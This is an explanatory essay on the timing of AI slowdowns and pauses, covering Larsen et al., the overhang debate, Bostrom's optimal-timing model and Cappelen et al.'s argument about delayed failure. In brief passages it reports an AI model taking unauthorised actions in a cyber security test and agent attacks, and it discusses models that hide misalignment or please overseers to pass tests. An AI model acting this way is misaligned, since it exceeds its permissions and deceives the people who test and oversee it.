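In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez proposed that many alignment researchers should stop doing technical research and try to buy time for the others. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were already doing this and recommended raising that to 40% to 60%. Buying time could mean testing models for dangerous behaviour, explaining the risks to staff at AI companies, or turning theoretical worries into experiments that those staff would take seriously.

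One argument for delaying dangerous AI is that a researcher who delays it by a year gives everyone in the field another year. Its proponents also thought the best researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. Suppose a field has 300 researchers, and ten of them each achieve as much as 50 of the others. In a day, the field does as much as 790 median researchers. A median researcher who gave up a year of technical work would make up for it by delaying dangerous AI by about 11 hours.

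Mistakes have equally large effects. If someone accidentally brought dangerous AI forward by one day, the field would lose more than two years of a median researcher's work. Larsen and colleagues acknowledged that many attempts to buy time had serious risks and would work only if people carried them out extremely well.

The 11-hour figure weights all time equally, but Larsen and colleagues thought a year of research with the help of AI assistants could be worth five to ten times as much as a year in 2022. Near the end, there would also be more researchers, and they would know what kind of system they had to make safe. A company that stopped because a test had revealed dangerous behaviour would gain this more valuable time. A general slowdown would lack some of these advantages.

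*Slowing AI*, an online essay on the final period before dangerous systems arrive, adds that governments and companies would probably take the risks more seriously by then. Companies could also apply safety methods directly to the model that needed them. But events might move much faster, with more people competing to influence them. Much also depends on whether anyone realises that dangerous systems are close.

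The case for saving time until late is strongest for a company's lead, because the company can use each month of it only once. If late months are worth five times as much as early ones, the company should save its lead if the chance that it will actually slow down later is above 20%. If late months are worth ten times as much, the threshold falls to 10%.

The AI Futures Project warns that a government that plans to slow AI down later might change its mind. By the time everyone agreed that AI had reached the level chosen for the slowdown, it might already have passed more dangerous levels. Slowing down early also sets a precedent and gives companies and regulators practice. In July 2026 the group's members disagreed about whether to start an aggressive slowdown immediately, but they all supported a moderate trial.

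An early slowdown doesn't always use up the leading companies' lead. *Slowing AI* points out that a temporary ban on training runs above a fixed size would mainly hold back the leaders while others caught up. More expensive chips would slow everyone about equally, and keeping research secret would slow followers more than leaders. A lasting law could also make later restrictions easier to introduce. The danger of using up the lead too soon therefore arises mostly when one company slows down alone or a rule restricts only the leaders.

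*Pause For Thought*, an essay on a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, describes a "surgical pause" that would begin just before dangerous AI arrived and end just before a less careful rival caught up. A two-year lead could allow a pause of almost two years. But possibly nobody will know when dangerous AI is about to arrive or how long the lead is. If the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are right, AI will probably match top human researchers in 2027, and a slowdown now would already be fairly late.

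### Whether research would stall without better models

If better models make safety research more productive, a pause on building them could slow the research it was meant to help. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that alignment researchers need to see how a model misbehaves, try a correction and check whether it worked. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

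Belrose's main evidence was the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers then had no general AI system to study, so they worked on theory and occasionally ran small experiments. She considered most of the results irrelevant to modern AI and some of them misleading. She expected that progress would stall again during a pause and that mistaken ideas would become entrenched because nobody could test them.

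Comparing a 2023 pause with the years before 2020 is less informative than it seems, because researchers in the pause would still have had GPT-4, and earlier researchers had nothing like it. *Pause For Thought* reports asking only a handful of alignment researchers, but they said GPT-4 still gave them plenty to do. Others in the debate doubted that GPT-4's good behaviour showed much about alignment, since a model might please people who have power over it while pursuing different goals. If they were right, there was a great deal left to study. Governments could also allow slightly stronger models if researchers ran out of useful experiments.

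David Manheim, another participant, complained that Belrose was attacking a proposal almost nobody had made. He wanted governments to prepare rules that would block dangerous models and permit those that developers had shown to be safe. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap did not guarantee that international regulation would follow.

Amodei now stands between the two sides. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. In his view, studying their alignment risks then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he considers 2026 models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and wants more time to study them.

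The 2026 attacks by OpenAI's agents support part of Belrose's argument, since researchers could hardly have learned from GPT-4 how a swarm of capable agents would behave. But the argument against pausing weakens as models improve, because researchers have more to investigate before they need the next one. It also applies less to most current proposals, which would slow the arrival of new models without stopping it.

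### Progress stored up during a pause

While a pause bars companies from training stronger models, chips and algorithms can keep improving. When the pause ends, companies can use all of those improvements at once. Participants in the 2023 debate called this an overhang.

Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, and so would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. Her calculation leaves out two other kinds of growth. A company's total computing power may double every six months as it buys more chips, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months.

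| Length of pause | Computing power per dollar | A company's total computing power | Efficiency of algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 16 times | 8 times |

After six months, a company with twice the computing power and algorithms 1.7 times as efficient could train a model as if it had 3.4 times its original computing power. After two years, it could train one as if it had 128 times as much. These are probably overestimates, because algorithms improve more slowly when nobody can test them on large models, and companies might buy fewer chips.

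Without a pause, the same growth would have produced several models of increasing strength, and researchers could have found problems in each before the next one arrived. A sudden jump skips those models and can also shorten the late period, when time is most valuable. Suppose a one-year pause adds 12 early months, but the stored-up chips then cut the final stage of development from 18 months to 12. If late months are worth five times as much, researchers gain 12 early months and lose the equivalent of 30. At that ratio, the pause helps only if it shortens the final stage by less than 2.4 months.

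Lifting a pause gradually would reduce the jump. Manheim agreed with Belrose that removing every limit at once would be dangerous, but he said nobody was proposing that. Belrose doubted that governments would manage a careful exit, because political pressure to lift the pause would grow as countries outside it caught up.

A longer agreement would allow a larger burst of AI progress once it ended. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if an international deal collapsed. To address this risk, *AI 2040* proposes an arrangement for mutually assured destruction of computing power. The group sees less need for this in a domestic slowdown, which would end sooner.

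Improvements in algorithms are harder to contain than chips. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith would therefore tighten limits on computing power as algorithms improve, which could probably keep a pause effective for a few years but not indefinitely.

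Companies also have reason to spend a pause preparing to race. The AI Futures Project notes that even if companies had to use all their chips to serve customers, their staff could find ways to run models more efficiently. Companies might also generate training data in advance. *Pause For Thought* adds that a six-month pause might change little, because companies probably spend longer than that preparing their next large model anyway.

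Countries may also be tempted to keep improving algorithms in secret because they expect their rivals to do so, which would make an agreement less stable. Ending a pause when companies meet a safety standard, instead of on a fixed date, would give them more reason to work on safety, but also more reason to press for an easy standard.

### Making companies use the time for safety

Governments could require companies to spend some of the time on safety. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum share of computing power for published safety research, an idea it credits to Evan Hubinger. The minimum would start at about 5% and rise to perhaps 25% if the research proved useful without advancing capabilities too much. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to safety nonprofits.

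A rule that simply required "safety research" would be hard to enforce, because much of this work also makes models more capable. Belrose gives the example of training on human feedback, which turned language models into assistants that were less likely to produce harmful answers and much more useful to customers. A regulator would have trouble classifying such a project, and the company would know far more than the regulator about its likely benefits.

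The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these judgements by requiring companies to publish the results and code. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would pay for the work alone, while its competitors shared the benefit. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work. They could exempt code that revealed a model's design, but would have instructions to make sure any progress in capabilities became public.

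Starting at 5% would limit the damage if a company cheated. In Li Gan's equation, research speed grows with the square root of the computing power a company spends on it, so a company that secretly raised its capabilities share from 50% to 55% would speed up by only about 5%. Cheating would bring a much larger gain under the group's full plan, which leaves 5% for capabilities and reserves 25% for safety. A company that spent both shares on capabilities would progress nearly two and a half times as fast as one that obeyed the rule.

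A company that had to publish everything might keep its best algorithms out of safety experiments, so the results might not apply to its most advanced models. Chinese companies could also read published work, which is one reason the group doesn't ask American companies to publish all their AI research while they are acting alone. The group considers it about as good to have auditors confirm that the work was safety research, estimate how much it helped capabilities, and adjust the minimum accordingly.

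Neither approach can guarantee good research. A company could meet a 25% minimum with experiments that use a lot of computing power but teach people little, and publication would reveal this only afterwards. Publication would at least let outside researchers see which companies did this and criticise them for it.

Some pacing rules could hinder safety work. If companies had to use nine-month-old models for AI research, their safety researchers would lose access to the best models. Carlsmith considers automated safety research the most important use of the time gained from a slowdown. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but it worries that companies would exploit the exemption. One solution is to allow newer models only for safety research that companies must publish.

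### How Anthropic is using its own delay

Anthropic is using its six-week delay mainly to improve security and alignment. The timing makes sense especially for security, because thieves could copy the weights as soon as they exist. But the AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government, so six weeks is probably enough for only part of the security work.

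Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks earlier in 2026, after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cyber security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. Those pauses followed known failures, which presumably gave staff something specific to investigate. Anthropic says no incident prompted the later delay, so its staff have a much broader task.

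Amodei also wants to use the time for legislation. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, limits on AI improving itself, and pacing. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the law would block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Six weeks is very little time to pass such a law, but a company that has already followed some of its rules can give legislators evidence that those rules are workable.

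Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could check how it used its chips and staff during the six weeks. They could also check whether security and alignment had improved by January. Such improvement would be stronger evidence that the delay was worthwhile.

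## Bostrom's model of how long to wait for safer superintelligence

Even if extra time makes AI safer, waiting longer may eventually do more harm than good. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate when that happens. His paper often favours a fairly short wait, which surprised some readers because he is known for warning that superintelligence could end humanity.

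The calculation counts only people who are alive now, which Bostrom calls a person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might be born later, and he left that analysis for another time. He also set aside what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether digital minds have moral status.

Bostrom argues that people might die during a delay whom superintelligence could have saved, since about 170,000 people die every day and he thinks it could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient might wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime. Bostrom rejects the popular comparison of developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

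### Launching now or never

The paper begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years.

If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it offers (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

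The threshold is so high because success would bring such a large gain. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom later told a critic that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". The model shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy. It also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower.

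### The waiting rule

To include that option, the model gives everyone a constant chance of dying each year. This is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400, or 0.07%, after a successful one. A failed launch kills everyone. The risk of failure falls as safety research continues:

P(t) = P₀ exp(−kt)

P₀ is the risk today, and k is the speed of safety progress. A person's expected remaining life, if the launch comes at time t, is

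E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁

The first term is the years lived before launch. The second is the chance of living until launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1/m₁ = 1,400 years that would follow.

Now suppose everyone waits slightly longer, by a time dt. Each person gains dt of ordinary life. The risk of failure falls by kP dt, which is worth kP dt/m₁ years. But each person also has a chance m₀ dt of dying first and losing the (1 − P)/m₁ years that a launch offers. Waiting stops paying when the gains equal the loss:

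1 + kP/m₁ = m₀(1 − P)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for P gives the level of risk at which to launch:

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

The paper's Appendix A gets the same answer by setting the derivative of E(t) to zero, and writes it as a waiting time:

t = (1/k) × ln(P₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁))

If the result is zero or negative, the best time to launch is now. With no safety progress (k = 0), the rule gives the 97% threshold again.

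The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%.

| Safety progress (k, per year) | Launch when risk is | Wait | Share of people who die waiting | Average remaining life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | Below 69% | None | None | 700 years |
| 0.03 | 44% | 4.1 years | 10% | 709 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years | 21% | 899 years |
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 6.3 years | 15% | 1,111 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3 years | 7% | 1,269 years |
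| 3 | 0.8% | 1.4 years | 3% | 1,343 years |

(The average of 700 years in the top row means an even chance of dying at once.)

Slow progress favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk so little. When k is 0.01, a year's work cuts the risk from 50% to 49.5%. In that year 2.5% of people die, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch. Waiting a year therefore saves about 0.5% of people, while about 1.25% die who would otherwise have lived.

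Fast progress also shortens the wait, but because it quickly removes most of the risk. When k is 3, the risk falls below 1% in less than a year and a half. Starting from a 50% risk, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, when k is about 0.08.

Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth because, as Gan points out, no one has measured how much protection safety research provides. In one example, he assumes that a 12-month pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which corresponds to a k of about 0.63. If progress continued at that speed, the best wait under Bostrom's rule would be nearly five years, by which time the risk would be just under 4%. But the 40% is a judgement, and safety research might achieve less in later years than in the first.

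### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter called the 1,400-year life expectancy after a successful launch arbitrary and said that a million or a billion years would have made the model recommend an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary. But a larger number would not generally lead to an immediate launch. With a 50% risk and a k of 0.1, even an endless life after launch would shorten the wait only from 9.5 years to 9.2. A much smaller gain in life expectancy would change the wait more. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the wait would be about 20 years.

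Bostrom also adds three features to the model one after another. He discounts future years by 3% a year, then assumes that life after launch would be twice as good, and finally assumes that people are reluctant to gamble the life they have for a much longer one. The table shows the waits he calculates from a starting risk of 50%.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
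| Basic model | 9.4 years | None |
| With discounting | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| With discounting and a better life | 6.7 years | None |
| With all three | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

When safety progress is moderate, the optimal wait stays between about 7 and 11 years. When progress is slow, it depends heavily on how much people value the distant future. Discounting the future usually lengthens the wait, because centuries of extra life then count for less. But if life after launch would be far better, an impatient person wants to reach it sooner.

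Older people have fewer years left, so their best wait is shorter. With the same 50% risk and a k of 0.1, under the basic rule someone with 60 years left should wait about 13 years, and someone with 10 years left should wait less than a month. Bostrom expects people who are old, ill or poor to benefit most from an early launch. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually launch sooner.

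The wait also depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. If weaker AI systems led to wars or new biological weapons that doubled everyone's yearly chance of dying, the 9.5-year wait would fall to about four years. Better medicine would lengthen the wait. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that a treatment would slow ageing by 90% within five years, they might prefer to launch in 50 years, because they would face less risk of dying over that time than they now face in ten.

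Some commenters suggested cryonics, which means preserving people's bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would justify a longer wait, but noted that very few people sign up for it.

### A burst of progress near the end

Bostrom expects safety research to progress moderately until AGI (artificial general intelligence) exists, because researchers can't yet study the system that matters most. Once they have it, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

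In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available immediately and safety progress then goes through four phases. The last column shows the result of applying the basic waiting rule to each phase.

| Phase | Length | Fall in risk per year | Launch if risk is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very fast progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 2% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 8% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 32% |
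| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | 54% |

If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to 35% by the end of the first phase and 26% by the end of the second. A 26% risk is still too high to launch while risk is falling by 25% a year, but low enough once progress slows to 5% a year. The best time to launch is therefore at the end of the second phase, 1.3 years after AGI arrives. A starting risk of 5% justifies a pause of only 3.6 months, while one of 80% justifies 6.3 years. Bostrom's fuller model, with all three extra features, gives the same pause lengths in this scenario.

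The burst also changes how fast developers should move beforehand. In another scenario, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then. If the risk starts at 50% and developers could skip those five years, their best choice under the model is to skip them and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch at a risk of 26% instead of 20%, but avoid five years in which about 12% of people would die. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a starting risk of 80%, however, the best choice under the model is not to skip the five years.

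This advice depends on the burst being real, and Bostrom's percentages for each phase are illustrative, not measured. Nora Belrose's argument that researchers learn more from real systems than from theory somewhat supports the general idea. But rushing to AGI is a poor plan if nobody can pause afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States leads China by only four to eight months, so a rival might launch first during a pause of 1.3 years.

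### Letting tests set the date

So far the model assumes everyone knows the risk. Bostrom also considers a case where the risk at the arrival of AGI is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another 20%. A system with a risk of r fails the test with probability r.

By the first test, about ten weeks into the very fast phase, the average estimate of the risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Passing the test would lower it to 24%, and failing would raise it to 64%. Developers should therefore use the test results to decide whether to launch or keep working, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In the scenario where AGI is available immediately, they would wait 1.4 years on average if the system's actual initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

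Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In that scenario, it raises the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster progress in the third phase, it cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk. Bostrom calculates a benefit from testing in all eight of his scenarios, but of at most 3.6%, partly because the simulated tests are rare and not very informative.

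In the model's simulated tests, more dangerous systems fail more often, but this may not be true of real tests. The mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment, in which case the most dangerous system could pass. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to delay a launch when the results are bad.

### How a pause can go wrong

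The waiting rule assumes that someone can simply choose how long to delay. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one. If campaigners' warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, people may ignore the next warning. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, with less public oversight.

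A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge may usually be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and after those decades, others with the same preference may have replaced them.

The model's recommended wait gets shorter as time passes because the risk falls. In the example with a 9.5-year wait, running the model again after one year would give 8.5 years. This answers a commenter who thought the model was flawed because anyone who ran it again a year later would get the same advice to wait.

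Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause, since that requires no new enforcement body and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban or an international treaty could last longer, which makes it more useful if the risk is high but more harmful if it outlives its purpose. He says his models don't support any particular policy on their own.

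### Counting future people

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*, his 2003 article on delays in technological development. As he now summarises it, even very long delays can in theory be right from an impersonal perspective if they make extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that future. It would therefore be worth waiting up to ten million years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, provided nothing else destroyed humanity first.

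That last condition is the subject of a simple model that Damon Binder published in 2021. Binder maximises the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch. If other dangers, such as nuclear war, have a constant chance h per year of causing extinction, this chance is

exp(−ht) × (1 − P(t))

With the same steady safety progress as before, it is highest when

P = h/(h + k)

This is Bostrom's rule with humanity's yearly risk of extinction in place of a person's yearly risk of death, and with no further risk after a successful launch. Humanity can wait longer because extinction is much less likely in a given year than one person's death. The table starts from a launch risk of 50% and assumes an h of 0.1% a year.

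| Safety progress (k, per year) | Wait if only people now alive count | Wait to maximise humanity's chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | None | 170 years |
| 0.1 | 9.5 years | 39 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 6.2 years |

The two perspectives differ most when safety progress is slow. At a k of 0.01, someone who counts only living people would accept a 50% risk of extinction today, while someone who wants humanity to survive would wait 170 years for the risk to fall to 9%. With faster progress, even the second person has no reason to wait for thousands of years. In Binder's model, giving up superintelligence for good is never the best choice as long as h stays above some fixed level, because the other dangers would eventually destroy humanity.

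Binder concluded from the gap between these thresholds that sharing a new safety technique could backfire. A leader who cares mainly about their own survival would launch at a higher risk than is best for humanity, so the technique might lower the risk enough to tempt that leader, but not enough to make launching best for humanity.

People don't have to give future generations full weight for the answer to change. In the forum discussion, a commenter reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. That would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and people would still expect to live another 1,008 years on average, down from 1,120. Every immediate launch in Bostrom's table became a wait of at least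 four years. (The commenter also found a mistake in the table. With a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

### Objections and replies

Most of the criticism is about Bostrom's choice to count only people now alive. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom present reckless conclusions as merely the result of a calculation. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for a later paper that might never appear. A forum commenter added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on any slim chance of immortality.

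Bostrom replied to the forum critics that he considers the person-affecting view at most one part of a more complicated ethical view, and that philosophers can learn by working out each part's consequences separately. He also argued that governments already act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. His critic pointed to rules on nuclear waste and climate change, and said that valuing future people less is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The rerun with a 10% sacrifice supports the critic, since even modest concern for future people lengthens the wait considerably.

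The model also leaves out much of what living people want. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, mentioned that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel. He accepted that people may want the world not to end, but said this belonged in the analysis he had postponed. The omission is large even from a person-affecting perspective, because the people who want the world to continue are alive today.

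Another commenter objected that death is not the worst possible outcome. If a few powerful people controlled superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model excludes this possibility, since a launch either kills everyone or gives them long and healthy lives. Including outcomes worse than death would lower the maximum risk at which launching makes sense.

Häggström also accused Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Kulveit expected other people to misuse the paper in this way, by quoting the calculation as a general reason to speed up AI. Bostrom said this was plausible, and that he had never been good at keeping to a message.

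Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a thousand-year life, would reject even 1%. When Kulveit raised a similar concern, Bostrom replied that a patient decides whether to have surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. With superintelligence, however, a few developers or governments could decide for everyone.

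## The argument that delay makes the eventual failure worse

In Bostrom's model, waiting is harmful because people die before superintelligence can save them. Waiting may also be harmful because a delayed failure could do more damage than an early one. In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that this makes some AI safety measures dangerous even when they work as intended.

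### The climber who asks for chalk

One example used to make this argument is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety device, but here it would only help her climb higher before she fell. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from much higher could kill her. Anyone who is sure she will fall should therefore refuse to give her the chalk.

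The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so that AI is more powerful, on average, when it comes.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the outcome worse.

Together, the second and third premises imply that safety measures make the expected outcome worse, so the fourth rules out using them. The first premise is needed because the obvious reason to use a safety measure is that it might prevent failure altogether.

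Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. A chatbot that gives someone instructions for a nerve agent has not failed in this sense unless at least that many people die.

People who make this argument don't apply it to safety measures in general. Locking a door doesn't make burglars more dangerous. The argument also doesn't apply to most of the delays in earlier sections. A burglar who needs an hour to open a safe instead of half an hour steals the same jewels, and catching Covid-19 after vaccination was less dangerous than catching it before.

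The second premise is open to question even for AI. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) adds that the danger also depends on what people let a system do and how well they contain its failures. But a weak correlation among past incidents is weak evidence about the worst that a far more capable system could do.

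In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle. They find its conclusion surprising and want people who work on AI safety to say which premise they reject.

### Three ways to reject the argument

Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to this. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, such as programmers, regulators and off switches ("bottlenecking"). Near-perfect safety requires great precision and gets harder with each improvement, while causing damage requires no precision (the "perfection barrier"). AI could help with safety, but even if its powers to protect and to harm were evenly matched, harm would sometimes get ahead by chance ("equilibrium fluctuation"), and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

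Unreliable safeguards can still make a reliable system if they fail independently. Dung and Mai, who cite the bottleneck argument, calculate that ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in only one in ten billion cases. If all ten share the same weaknesses, they fail together 10% of the time. Bottlenecks are therefore most worrying when many safeguards rely on the same staff or equipment. Chance lapses also don't make eventual failure certain if the hazard rate falls fast enough.

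Another reply is to limit the damage when AI fails, which is called mitigation. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation faces the same three obstacles and that nobody can undo a death. They also warn that mitigation can change when failures happen. Suppose potential damage grows with the square of time, so that a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If a measure shifts the failure from year 10 to either year 5 or year 15, with equal probability, the average date stays the same but the expected damage rises from 100 to (25 + 225)/2 = 125.

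This is a reason to worry about the timing of failures but not about limiting their damage. If the same measure also cut the damage by a third, the expected damage would be 83. If it capped the damage at 100, the figure would be 62.5. The philosophers accept that some measures both prevent and mitigate. Handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slipped, so they could be worth having even if she climbed higher.

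The third reply, which the philosophers call holism, is that the first failure isn't all that matters. One version is that AI may do enough good to outweigh the damage from its eventual failure. They consider this too speculative to rely on, since a powerful AI could cure cancer or create a horrific virus. Another version is that people would learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. The philosophers answer that if safety measures make each failure worse, repeating the process doesn't help.

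The most troublesome case for this argument involves a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Someone can save only the village. Doing so makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but it is clearly right because it saves 2,000 lives. Preventing smaller catastrophes makes sense for the same reason, even if a larger one is coming anyway.

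Cappelen and colleagues respond that nobody can be sure that a final AI catastrophe will happen, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safety could also bring the catastrophe forward, because AI that seems safe attracts more investment. But they concede that this case is complicated. This matters because their second premise assumes that a worse first failure means a worse outcome overall.

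### How likely a lasting fix has to be

Few people are certain that AI will fail, so it's useful to know how much doubt the argument can survive. Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of damage and a late one 100. If a safety measure postpones the failure, there is a probability q that a lasting fix arrives first. The expected damage with the delay is

(1 − q) × 100

Suppose an immediate failure would cause 10 units of damage and a delayed failure would cause 100. Delay then reduces the expected damage only if the chance of a fix arriving before the failure is above 90%. With an 80% chance, delay would double the expected damage, from 10 to 20. Even a 90% chance is hard to achieve. If the fix takes five years and the hazard rate is constant, the safety measure needs an expected time to failure of about 47 years.

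For an early cost E and a late cost L, the general condition is

q > 1 − E/L

If an early failure would do 10 units of damage and a late one 100, delay reduces the expected damage only when the chance of finding a fix in the meantime is above 90%. Leaving aside the benefits of AI, this threshold depends only on the ratio of early to late damage. If emergency plans capped the late damage at 50, the threshold would fall to 80%, and a cap of 20 would lower it to 50%. If a late failure did no more damage than an early one, any chance of a fix would justify the delay. If AI did 30 units of good during the delay that an early failure would have prevented, the threshold would fall from 90% to 60%.

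So far the calculation assumes that an early failure rules out a late one. In reality, developers might repair the immediate problem and carry on. If r is the chance that the late failure follows anyway, an early failure costs E + rL in expectation, and the condition becomes

q > 1 − r − E/L

The table gives the chance of a fix that a delay needs when an early failure costs 10.

| Chance that a late failure follows an early one | Late cost 100 | Late cost 50 | Late cost 20 |
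| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 25% | 65% | 55% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | Any chance |
| 75% | 15% | 5% | Any chance |

The top row is the case most favourable to Cappelen and colleagues, in which one early disaster is enough to prevent a larger one. If an early disaster would change nothing, as in the terrorist example, delay is always better. In intermediate cases with a late cost of 100, delay is still better even if it is up to ten percentage points less likely than an early disaster to prevent the late failure. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much people would learn from an early disaster.

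### Measures that also stop the climb

A late failure does more harm only because AI becomes more powerful during the delay. The next table shows how the threshold depends on that growth, again assuming that an early failure would rule out a late one.

| Growth in potential damage | 1-year delay | 3-year delay | 5-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Any chance | Any chance | Any chance |
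| 10% a year | 9% | 25% | 38% |
| Doubles every year | 50% | 88% | 97% |

Some safety measures can encourage companies to release AI models sooner or build bigger ones, which could make an eventual failure worse. For example, better safeguards would probably have led Anthropic to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public sooner. Training on human feedback made language models more useful as well as safer, which encouraged companies to build bigger ones.

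*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a 2025 forum post, makes the related argument that solving the safety problems company leaders understand leaves less time to solve the ones they don't. Leaders are unlikely to release a model with problems they understand, so solving those problems brings the release forward. The post also gives alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that work on today's models may build the knowledge needed for the harder problems. It recommends explaining obscure problems to decision-makers to give them a reason to wait.

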